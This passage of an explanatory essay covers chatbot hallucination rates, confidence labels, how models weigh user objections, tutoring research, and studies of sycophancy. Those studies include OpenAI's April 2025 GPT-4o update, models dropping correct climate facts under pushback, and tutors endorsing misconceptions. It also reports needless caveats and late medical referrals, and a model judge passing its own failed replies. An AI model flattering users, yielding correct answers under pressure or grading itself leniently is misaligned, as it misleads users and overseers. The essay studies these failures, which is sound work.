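In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second for accuracy according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In the firm's October figures it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Each rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it failed to answer correctly, not out of all the questions.

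The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong overall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, with 79 right answers in 100. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was 67, so it must have given about 12 wrong answers. That is about 57% of the 21 questions it didn't get right, but only about 13% of the roughly 91 it answered.

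LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had a rate of only 8%. If it could correctly answer 20 of the 100 questions (an invented figure), it would get about 6 of the other 80 wrong and decline 74, so nearly a quarter of the answers it gave would be wrong. A user would have more reason to doubt an answer from the small model, even though its rate is far lower.

A model can give a wrong answer without guessing in the ordinary sense. If many web pages repeat a mistake, it may have learned the mistake as thoroughly as it learned the boiling point of ethanol. The test also uses questions with agreed answers, so it can't measure how a model handles the café owner's question about jobs.

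Developers also use the term "hallucination rate" for other quantities. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra, gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within hours (Fortune, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model at 51%. The gap is too wide for these figures to measure the same quantity, and such a percentage means little to someone who doesn't know what it is a percentage of. Artificial Analysis had put OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 92%, and the drop to 51% came without any loss of accuracy, so a high rate of guessing is not a fixed property of language models.

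### What might help

One remedy is for models to admit ignorance more often. Ordinary tests discourage this. If a right answer earns a point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds a tenth of a point on average. Artificial Analysis' net score subtracts a point for a wrong answer, so a guess with probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Guessing then raises the expected score only when p is above 50%. A user who would be harmed more by a false belief than helped by a true one would want a higher threshold, such as 90% if the harm would be nine times the benefit.

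The model could also answer and state how sure it is. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to do this, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. But even an accurate statement of confidence can mislead. People Warren and colleagues interviewed took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the reply that was right, or how closely the reply matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. She would check an answer marked "85% confident" less than someone who took the figure to mean that about one such answer in seven is wrong.

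In the main experiment, confidence labels and source icons had small effects on trust. Differences between the types of display disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, at which point they no longer needed a label to judge it. The researchers had attached the confidence labels to right and wrong answers alike, so the labels could not have helped anyone tell them apart. The experiment therefore does not show how much accurate labels would help. Warren and colleagues cite research on older AI systems which found that numerical confidence could help people decide when to rely on a system.

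Inaccurate confidence labels can also do harm. People lost more trust when a high-confidence answer proved wrong than when a low-confidence one did. One interviewee said he would be "very mad" about a confident mistake and would probably not use AI again, which would quickly turn over-trust into under-trust.

Sources help mainly the users who check them. In another experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, links made people more confident in their answers. Those who verified the sources were better at judging when to rely on the model, although they still accepted some wrong answers. Interviewees preferred displays that quoted the passage behind each claim, since a quotation is quicker to read than a linked page. But a quotation can be taken out of context, and chatbots have sometimes invented sources.

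Liao and Sundar tested ways of prompting people to verify a chatbot's replies. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, a second had to click a button that checked the reply before they could continue, a third could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had no such feature. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, as nearly half of those given the choice did. People who choose to check may already be more doubtful, so the button may not account for all of their lower trust. A compulsory check avoids this problem, but users who face one after every reply may soon click without reading. Outside an experiment, the checking tool would also make mistakes, and people could trust it too much.

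### When warnings cost too much

Warnings can also reduce trust that a model deserves. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. How much this matters depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a user would accept every answer without a disclaimer, but a standing disclaimer makes her reject one in ten, right and wrong alike. If the model is right 80% of the time, she rejects four right answers for every wrong one. If it is right 95% of the time, she rejects 19. A disclaimer that was sensible for an early chatbot can therefore do more harm than good once the model improves, even if its wording is still true.

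Warren and colleagues suggest erring on the side of caution, because people think following wrong advice is worse than ignoring right advice. That makes sense for mixing cleaning products, where a user who ignores the chatbot simply doesn't mix them. It is less clear for the blood-pressure drug, because a patient who rejects the correct dose may go untreated. Askell and Carlsmith count needless warnings and caveats among the ways Claude can fail its users.

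The objection is much weaker against a warning that appears only where the model is unreliable. If the chatbot that got 80 of 100 answers right flagged only its 25 answers about permits, the flagged answers would include 15 of its 20 errors. At five minutes each, checking them would take the user about two hours, compared with more than eight hours for all 100.

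## When a chatbot should give way to the user

A café owner might contradict a chatbot three times in one afternoon. She asks about licences, and when the chatbot explains how to get one for alcohol, she says she meant one for tables on the pavement. When she mentions that she runs the café alone, the chatbot says she must be lonely, and she says she isn't lonely, just short of sleep. Then the chatbot says a pavement licence lasts one year, and she says it lasts two.

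The model should normally accept the user's first two objections straight away, because she knows what she meant and how she feels, while the model can only infer these things from her words. The length of a licence depends on the council's rules, not on her wishes or feelings, so the model needs evidence before it changes its answer. Her objection may be part of that evidence, since she might have the licence in front of her.

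Conversation analysts, who study how people talk to one another, distinguish whether a speaker is in a position to know something from how certain the speaker sounds. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to chatbots. On this view, disagreement arises when someone speaks with great certainty about a matter that the listener regards as hers to know, as in the remark about loneliness.

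The user's authority over her own experience doesn't extend to what caused it or what other people did. If she feels dizzy after taking a new pill, the model should accept that she feels dizzy, but whether the pill caused it is a medical question. If she felt ignored at a meeting, it doesn't follow that anyone was ignoring her. A similar limit applies to requests. She can tell the model which licence she meant, but that doesn't mean her town issues it.

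### How much an objection is worth

Suppose a model is 95% sure of a factual answer, and its answers at that confidence are right 95% of the time. Suppose also that users object to 10% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The table compares this model with one that is 60% sure.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Model 95% sure | Model 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that users object to | 95 | 60 |
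| Wrong answers that users object to | 15 | 120 |
| Chance that an answer is right after an objection | about 86% | about 33% |

The first model should keep its answer, perhaps with a little less confidence. The second should give way, at least on a yes-or-no question, because the user's answer is now twice as likely to be right as its own. On a question with many possible answers, the second model should stop asserting its answer but needn't adopt the user's, because the remaining 67% probability may be spread over several answers.

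Only the ratio between the two rates of objection matters. If users object k times as often to wrong answers as to right ones, then

odds after the objection = odds before ÷ k.

A model that is 95% sure has odds of 19 to 1. With k = 3, these fall to about 6.3 to 1, or 86%. On a yes-or-no question, the model should keep its answer if its starting confidence is above k/(k + 1), which is 75% when k is 3.

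The value of k depends on the user and the question. An official who issues pavement licences would rarely dispute a right answer about them, so her k might be 30, enough to lower the probability that the model is right from 95% to 39%. But anyone can type "I work for the council", so k should be lower when the model has only the user's word for it. On some questions k is below 1. Many people think the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 10 cents, so the correct answer, 5 cents, will probably draw more objections than a wrong one, and an objection is, if anything, a small sign that the answer is right.

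Repeating an objection adds no evidence. Someone convinced that the model is wrong will say so again whether or not it is, so the second objection is equally likely in both cases and its k is 1. If three people checked the answer separately and all objected, the probability that the 95% model is right would fall to 41%, but if one person objects three times, it should stay at 86%, the same as after one objection.

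A chatbot should give more weight to a user's reason than to a bare objection, because it can assess the reason directly. If a café owner disputes its answer about when her licence expires and quotes the line that gives the date, the chatbot should change its answer, however sure it was. A chatbot with web search can also look up the council's rules, which is usually better than either insisting or conceding.

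All of this assumes that a model has a sensible level of confidence and adjusts it sensibly. Alnasser and colleagues cite work by Dharshan Kumaran and others which found that models tend to be too sure of their first answer and then overreact when someone contradicts it. The same model can therefore seem stubborn in one conversation and too ready to give way in another.

### What models do when users object

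To find out how models respond to being challenged, Alnasser and colleagues wrote 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third asked for facts, a third for explanations and a third for advice. After each model answered, they sent it one of six kinds of challenge, in a mild, medium or strong version.

| Challenge | What it disputes | Example | Used on |
|---|---|---|---|
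| Factual correction | Truth of the claim | "That's completely false." | Facts |
| Evidence | Grounds for the claim | "That's baseless." | All questions |
| Competence | The model's knowledge or ability | "Your reasoning is flawed." | All questions |
| Established knowledge | Fit with what the field accepts | "That contradicts standard interpretations." | Explanations, advice |
| Role | The right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." | Advice |
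| Accountability | Safety of the advice | "That advice could cause real harm." | Advice |

This produced 2,310 scenarios, and 14 models gave 32,340 replies to the challenges. Another model labelled each reply on four layers: what happened to the original claim, whom the reply treated as the authority, how it handled the disagreement socially, and what support it offered.

The models kept their claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. But they validated the user, for example by apologising or agreeing, in 85% of replies, and openly pushed back in only 2.3%. So the typical reply sounded like a concession even though the model kept its claim. When a user disputed the year the Berlin Wall fell, one model told him he was right, repeated that it fell in 1989, and apologised for the error.

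Models kept their claim in 59% of the replies that contained an apology and in 68% of those that didn't, so an apology is weak evidence that the answer has changed. Apologies became more common as the challenges became stronger, rising from 22.5% of replies to 42.4%. A user may mistake a merely polite apology for a correction. A named source would best help a doubtful user check the claim, but only 12% of replies gave one, while 56% offered reasoning.

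Keeping the claim was nearly always right on the factual questions, because about 96% of the first answers were correct. The researchers also sent their challenges regardless of whether an answer was right, so a challenge was no evidence of an error. The models had no access to that information, but even if users objected three times as often to wrong answers as to right ones, a challenge should have lowered a model's confidence only from 96% to 89%. The explanations and advice can't be checked against an answer key, and some of the softened replies may have been improvements.

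Models also passed authority to someone else most often when users challenged their advice. They did so in 28% of those replies, compared with 6% for facts and 3% for explanations. The rate was 57% for health advice and 49% for legal advice, but only about 14% for politics, where there is no obvious professional to recommend. In one case, a model suggested ibuprofen or naproxen to someone with frequent migraines. When the user challenged it, the model said that it was not authorised to give medical advice and that the user should see a professional.

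Seeing a doctor about frequent migraines is sensible, but the user's challenge contained no new information about their health. If the referral was right, it belonged in the first reply, because a user who hadn't objected would have received only the names of two painkillers.

The kind of challenge also affected how often models kept their advice. They kept it 9.4 percentage points more often than their average for advice when users questioned its grounds, and 6.7 points less often when users said the model wasn't qualified to advise. The first result is reasonable, because a question about grounds gives the model a chance to explain them. Giving way more often over qualifications is harder to defend, because the model already lacked them when it gave the advice.

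Models varied widely in how often they dropped a claim. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model in 40%. Size doesn't explain the gap, because a Qwen model about as small as DeepSeek's dropped its claim in only 1.8%. The researchers attribute such differences to choices in training. All 14 models are now at least several months old, some much older, so the figures are better evidence of how widely models can vary than of how today's models behave. The replies were also hard to label. Two human experts agreed on what had happened to the claim in only 69% of the replies they both read, although they mostly disagreed about how much the model had softened the claim rather than whether it had kept it.

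Each of these users objected only once. *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, published by UNESCO and University College London in November 2026, tested models under sustained pressure. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the study challenged correct answers from 15 models in stages, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally with made-up evidence. Every model gave way at some point, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

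About eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first sign of disagreement. So if about 33 of every 100 right answers changed, roughly 26 did so at the first objection, which is far too many. A model might reasonably become less sure of an obscure emissions figure when a user presents a plausible document that the model can't check. But if it is 99.9% sure that carbon dioxide is the main driver of recent warming, one objection with k = 3 should leave it 99.7% sure, and one with k = 30 should still leave it 97% sure.

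### Why training rewards agreement

A model can become sycophantic even if no one intends it, because post-training steers it toward the replies that human raters prefer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these ratings as one of several scores, or reward signals, that the company combines. Some signals measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it.

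People's approval is an imperfect measure of quality. The experiment by Warren and colleagues showed that people who can judge an answer only by reading it rate wrong answers almost as highly as right ones. But they can easily tell whether a reply agrees with them, so even a mild preference for agreement can affect their ratings as much as accuracy does. Mrinank Sharma and others found in 2024 that sycophancy was common among models trained on human ratings, and traced it partly to the ratings.

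An invented example shows how a small change can tip the balance. A user asks whether he was right to send an angry email. A frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w in the total and quality has the rest, the scores are

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

Training favours the frank reply when w is below one-third and the flattering reply when w is above it. A developer might consider raising w from 0.30 to 0.35 a minor adjustment, but it would make training favour the flattering reply.

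Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

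The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because a model that has learned to please them will do well. OpenAI has since said it would add tests for sycophancy and let such problems block a release.

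This explanation is OpenAI's own. The company called it an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes. OpenAI's later models more closely follow its Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. But it gives no separate figure for sycophancy, and its 596 test prompts mostly involve simple, everyday situations rather than users who keep pushing.

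### How agreement affects people

A model can flatter someone without accepting any false statement. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the model contradicts her but still tells her she is in the right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions.

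The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, including forging a supervisor's signature. Forum users can be wrong, and they tend to share a culture, but a model that sides with the writer against such verdicts about half the time gives people little help in seeing their own faults.

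The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to do one or the other. After the live chat, people whose model had endorsed their actions rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been endorsed.

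People preferred the model that agreed with them. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. In one experiment, participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but the reply changed their view of the dispute just as much.

Because every participant received either endorsement or criticism, the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from each. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. If the critical model made people doubt themselves more than they would have alone, flattery did less harm than the difference suggests. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who felt more certain afterwards may have been right. The experiments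 also measured what people intended after a single conversation, not what they later did.

Still, the effect has a plausible explanation. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. The model has only the user's side of a quarrel. It can accept that she felt humiliated, which is her own experience, without accepting her account of what her sister intended, and it can point out that her sister might describe the evening differently.

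### Correcting someone who didn't ask

Suppose the café owner asks a model to shorten her business plan, which assumes that the pavement licence lasts two years. The model is confident that it lasts one year, and has to decide whether to mention the error even though she didn't ask for a fact-check.

One argument against correcting users unasked is that it is a form of epistemic paternalism. Goldman used this term in a 1991 article. His main example was the courtroom, where a judge may keep relevant evidence, such as a defendant's earlier crimes, from jurors who might give it too much weight. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended some paternalism of this kind in a 2013 book. In his account, a paternalist interferes with someone's freedom to inquire as she sees fit, without consulting her, in order to improve what she believes or knows.

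The correction seems to fit, because the owner has chosen what to look into and the model directs her attention elsewhere for her own good without asking her. Adults are generally entitled to decide which of their beliefs to examine. A friend who kept correcting people at dinner would be tiresome even if he were always right, and a chatbot could do the same to millions of people.

The usual reply is that a correction with reasons isn't interference, because the owner can check, dispute or ignore it, whereas jurors can't consider evidence that a judge has excluded. The model could hardly consult her first anyway, because asking "Do you want to know about a mistake in your plan?" already tells her that there is one. Ahlstrom-Vij would add that people tend to overrate their own judgement, so those who most need correcting are often the least likely to ask.

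This reply is convincing only if users feel free to disagree. In Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiment, people who consulted the assistant followed about 80% of its wrong answers. A user who treats a model as an authority may give up a true belief because of a bare "That's incorrect". If the model instead says that the council renews these licences every April and links to the page, she can check the claim herself. The reply also doesn't cover a model that raises the point again in every message or won't shorten the plan until she agrees, which does interfere with what she is trying to do.

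With the business plan, the model should probably mention the error once, explain it briefly and shorten the plan as she asked, because the licence affects her costs and she would almost certainly want to know. A slip about the year of a film in a birthday message to a friend is rarely worth mentioning. If the model were only 60% sure about the licence, it would do better to suggest that she check, since a flat correction would be wrong four times in ten. A correction is also not paternalistic when it protects someone else. If her plan relied on illegally deducting the cost of broken plates from her staff's wages, the model would have a reason to speak up for their sake.

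She might reply irritably that she is sure about the two years. The Model Spec requires an explicit instruction before a model takes a different factual stance, and her reply isn't one. OpenAI's reason is that a user can see a change she has asked for, but not one caused by the mood of the conversation. If she tells the model to write the plan on the assumption that the licence lasts two years, it can do so without pretending that she has persuaded it, and she remains in charge of her document.

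The rule leaves some cases open. "Just agree with me" is explicit, but it could mean "drop the subject" or "tell me it's true", and the model can drop the subject without saying the claim is true. An assumption the user asked for may also stop applying later in the conversation. If the owner asks ten messages later how much to set aside for licence fees next year, a model still using the two-year assumption might answer "nothing". Her earlier instruction covered the plan, but she is now asking what she will have to pay, so the model should tell her that she will probably need to renew.

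A pupil who disputes a correction raises a different problem, because she has come to the chatbot to learn. Her objection may reveal the misunderstanding she needs help with, and a chatbot that withdraws a sound correction to keep her happy leaves that misunderstanding in place.

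## Teaching compared with giving the answer

Suppose a pupil is solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. She multiplies out the bracket as 3x − 4, gets x = 9 and asks a chatbot whether that is right. Her answer is wrong because the 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket, so the left side is 3x − 12 and x = 17. The chatbot could tell her this in several ways.

| Reply | Example | What is left for the pupil to do |
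|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "No, x = 17." | Nothing |
| Hint | "Look again at how you multiplied out the bracket." | Find the mistake and solve the equation again |
| Socratic question | "If x were 10, what would 3(x − 4) be? And 3x − 4?" | Get 18 and 26, see that they differ, and work out why |
| Worked explanation | "The 3 multiplies both terms, so 3x − 12 = 2x + 5. Subtract 2x and add 12 on both sides, and x = 17." | Follow the steps |

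Any of these replies can give the student x = 17 to write in her exercise book. The test of whether the reply taught her anything is whether she can solve another equation, such as 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4, on her own the next day. If she still multiplies only the first term in the brackets by 5, she will get x = 3 instead of x = 7.

Psychologists distinguish learning from performance, which is how well someone does while practising. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) separates the work a person produces with an AI's help from what she can do unaided. Learning is the change in her unaided ability from before she had the help to afterwards, including after a delay and on new kinds of problem. A direct answer can earn a pupil full marks for the assisted work without improving what she can do unaided.

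Fan separates the help a system offers from what the learner does with it. One pupil who reads "x = 17" will work backwards until she finds her mistake, while another will answer every Socratic question with "just tell me". The form of a reply doesn't show how much a pupil learned, so researchers have to test her without the chatbot.

### Better practice, worse tests

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues found in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) that a chatbot can raise pupils' practice scores while lowering their performance without it. Their 2023 trial, with nearly a thousand high-school maths pupils, gave one group plain GPT-4 and another a version instructed to give hints instead of solutions. Compared with pupils who had no AI, practice grades rose by 48% with the plain version and by 127% with the hints. Once the researchers removed the tools, pupils who had used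 the plain version got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The hints largely prevented this harm. But Fan describes the hint group as showing no detectable deficit, which is a modest result given that their practice grades had been more than double those of pupils without AI.

A similar pattern has appeared in adults using a newer model than GPT-4. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 Americans practised on 11 fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had been given the AI solved 71% of them, compared with 77% in the control group, a difference of 0.2 SD. An earlier version of the experiment found a much larger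 gap, but the way it excluded weak participants had probably exaggerated the difference.

Most people in the AI group (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%. This last group did 12 points better than the control group after almost the same practice, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of those who asked for hints, so their score is weak evidence that hints are harmless. The groups had done about equally well on a pretest, but it consisted of three easy problems.

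Liu and colleagues also argue that AI makes people give up sooner, but this is less certain. In the first experiment, people who had lost access to the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, against 11% in the control group. In the second, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants got the same pay whatever they answered, so they had less reason to learn fractions than a pupil with an exam coming up.

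Professional programmers have more to gain from learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 of them had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. That half scored about 4 points lower out of 27 (0.74 SD) than the others on a quiz taken afterwards without AI. They also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the result runs against his employer's interest.

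The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, which was irritating but gave them practice. Four of the programmers with the assistant had it write everything, and they averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write the code, then asked it how the code worked, and averaged 86%. Seven asked only about concepts, averaged 65%, and took only two or three minutes longer than the four who had delegated everything. These results suggest that what someone does after seeing the answer matters more than whether she sees it, but the groups are far too small to establish much, and the programmers chose their own methods.

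### Trials in which AI helped

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite with an ordinary chatbot. In the study, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write a 500-word essay on it. Only one of the two groups could use ChatGPT. On a five-question test straight afterwards, without AI, the ChatGPT group scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher, or roughly one extra right answer for every three students. A week later the gain was 3.9 points (0.21 SD), and the essays the ChatGPT group then wrote unaided were also somewhat better.

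Only about 70% of the students who could use AI did so. Assuming that access had no effect on the rest, the immediate gain among users was about 0.4 standard deviations. Most users asked ChatGPT to explain things. Those who had it write their essay lost their advantage within a week, but they were only 9% of users, or about seven people. As with the programmers, the students chose how to use the AI themselves.

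Whole courses are harder to study than 35-minute sessions because teachers, exams and students all vary. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools that instructors built for their own classes. A random draw decided whether each class got its tool immediately or a term later. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics. The tools included coaches that asked questions, tutors for exam practice, and simulated companies for students to interview. Students took their exams without AI, and Li and colleagues compared each class's results with those from earlier years.

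Scores rose by 0.26 SD when the researchers analysed classes and by 0.32 SD when they analysed students. A gain of 0.26 SD lifts the middle student above about 60% of an otherwise similar class, but the 95% interval for that estimate is wide, running from close to zero (0.02) to 0.51. Students were no more engaged or satisfied than before. Li and colleagues could not tell which tools had worked. Nothing suggests that students in the waiting classes stopped using ChatGPT at home, so the trial is better evidence about adding a well-made tool than about AI compared with no AI.

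A chatbot tutor might also be better than nothing but worse than a person. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026), a study by the company Handshake AI, tested this with 2,383 participants. Each took half of a practice GRE, the American entrance exam for graduate study, then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. On a second test, people with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than the video group, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27.

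The AI tutors' average gain was 0.6 points below the human tutors', with a 90% interval from 2.2 points below to 1.0 above. This met the criterion for equivalence that Northcutt and colleagues had set, which required the whole interval to lie within about 4 points of zero. They also showed equivalence for mathematics alone, but could not show it for verbal questions, where the human tutors had the highest average. The cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents a session. The study covered one hour of preparation and a test right after it, so any advantage human tutors have in keeping a discouraged student going for a whole year would not show up.

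### Why the results differ

The task is part of the explanation. People learn fractions by practicing them, so every answer an AI supplies removes some practice. Contractor and Reyes' students had to understand a text, and when a chatbot explains a difficult paragraph, the reader still has to understand it. Someone can ask a chatbot for both answers and explanations on the same assignment, which is why both appeared in the students' logs.

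How much students learn also depends on how long they study. In that experiment, both groups spent the same amount of time on average, and students with AI shifted some of it from writing to reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, a student who finishes early can stop studying. If AI helps her learn 20% more per hour but she studies 40% less, she learns 72% as much as she would have without it (1.2 × 0.6). Something like this may have happened at the University of Maryland, where Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a trial with 2,379 undergraduates, described in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Access to a tutor built into the course lowered final grades by 0.37 SD among sections of the same course, and activity on the course website fell by 0.90 SD.

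Li and colleagues think their result was better than most because instructors who knew their students had designed the tools. That is plausible, since most of these instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer, and Bastani and colleagues' safeguards likewise made pupils do more of the work. But Li and colleagues compared their tools with the usual teaching, not with tools that somebody else had designed. The difference between their trial and the Maryland one could equally come from the subjects, the exams or how much students used the tools.

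The results also depend on what the control group did. StudentBench's control group watched videos unrelated to the exam, and might have closed some of the gap by spending an hour with a textbook instead. In Bastani and colleagues' study, the control group practised maths.

These explanations fit the trials, but no one has confirmed them. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pooled many earlier studies, found no significant differences by type of task, length of study, platform or version of the model, but the studies may have been too small to reveal any. Fan cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which had enough participants to detect the effects being tested. Stanford SCALE's *Impact* page lists 172 entries under randomised trials, so anyone who wants to show that AI helps or harms learning can easily find a few that support the claim.

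### When a question stops helping

Many developers and teachers have concluded that a tutor should hold back the answer. Deciding how long to wait is an old problem, which the psychologists Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the assistance dilemma in 2007. The pupil misses the useful part of the struggle if the tutor helps too early, but stays stuck if the tutor waits too long.

*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,260 real sessions between chemistry students and an AI tutor instructed never to solve the problem. A student counted as stuck after a wrong answer, an expression of doubt or a request for help. The tutor's questions helped most when a student first got stuck. With each further turn a student stayed stuck, the odds of recovering on the next turn fell by about 13%, so after five more turns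 they had roughly halved (0.873⁵ ≈ 0.51).

After one of the tutor's prepared questions failed, students recovered 28% of the time if the tutor repeated it and 40% of the time if the tutor addressed the mistake instead. The tutor didn't choose between these at random, and it may have repeated questions to the most confused students, so the true advantage of addressing the mistake could be smaller. Still, the pattern makes sense for the pupil with the bracket. If she works out 18 and 26 and still can't see what went wrong, asking for the two numbers again is pointless. The tutor should tell her that the 3 multiplies the 4 as well, then give her another bracket to try.

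In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026), 132 students in a first programming course worked with one of four assistants. Two were Socratic and could only ask questions, while the other two gave brief explanations but no complete solutions. One of each kind could see the problem and the student's code. Students gave the Socratic assistant that could see both the lowest rating for helping them finish the tasks, 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the others. One student called it "super rigid". Perhaps students find questions more annoying when the assistant can see their mistake.

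The assistant was there to make students do the work, so a low rating for finishing the task isn't evidence of poor teaching. Eastwood and colleagues also asked students to explain one of the errors afterwards, and recorded how many had turned to another chatbot. On both measures, the differences between the groups were small enough to be chance, although the group with the low rating again had the highest share using another chatbot, at 23%. Any tutor that withholds answers has this practical limit, because frustrated students can go elsewhere for them.

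### Tutors that take back a correction

A chatbot tutor can also fail by giving way when a pupil disputes a correct explanation. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, use the term pedagogical sycophancy for a tutor that has reason to correct a misconception but endorses or blurs it once the student presses for agreement. This is a special case of models' general sycophancy towards users. It is worse in some respects because a pupil is badly placed to check the tutor's answer.

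The study tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, on 252 misconceptions from six subjects. In each scripted conversation, a student stated a misconception, the model replied, and the student then applied one of three kinds of pressure. The table gives the share of second replies in which the model gave in to the pressure, with invented examples about the bracket.

| Pressure | Example | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
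|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced ideas out of place | "But they're equal in arithmetic modulo 8." | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | "My notes say you only multiply the first term." | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Feelings | "Please don't tell me I'm wrong again." | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The first example is awkward because it is true in arithmetic modulo 8, where numbers that differ by 8 count as the same. There, 3x − 12 and 3x − 4 are equal for any whole number x. A good tutor can say so and add that the homework uses ordinary arithmetic, where they aren't equal.

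Overall, the models gave way in 14.1% of 4,529 replies. The real figure may be higher. Two models judged the replies, and the researchers decided the cases where they disagreed. As a judge, GPT-5.2 passed all its own replies, including 322 that the final count treated as failures. When the researchers reread 98 replies on which both judges had agreed, they found 10 more failures. If that proportion held for all such replies, the overall rate would be about 23%.

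A tutor is sometimes right to give way. If a pupil's textbook counts zero as a natural number and the tutor's explanation didn't, the tutor should follow the textbook, because whether zero counts is a convention. Harsh correction can also make a pupil stop trying. Kasneci and Kasneci accept both points, and they don't count a warm or cautious reply as a failure. A tutor can tell a pupil that her mistake is very common and that the rest of her working was fine, as long as it doesn't suggest that her wrong answer, 3x − 4, might be correct. The test used scripted students, so it can't show how often real pupils push back like this or whether they remember the wrong version afterwards.

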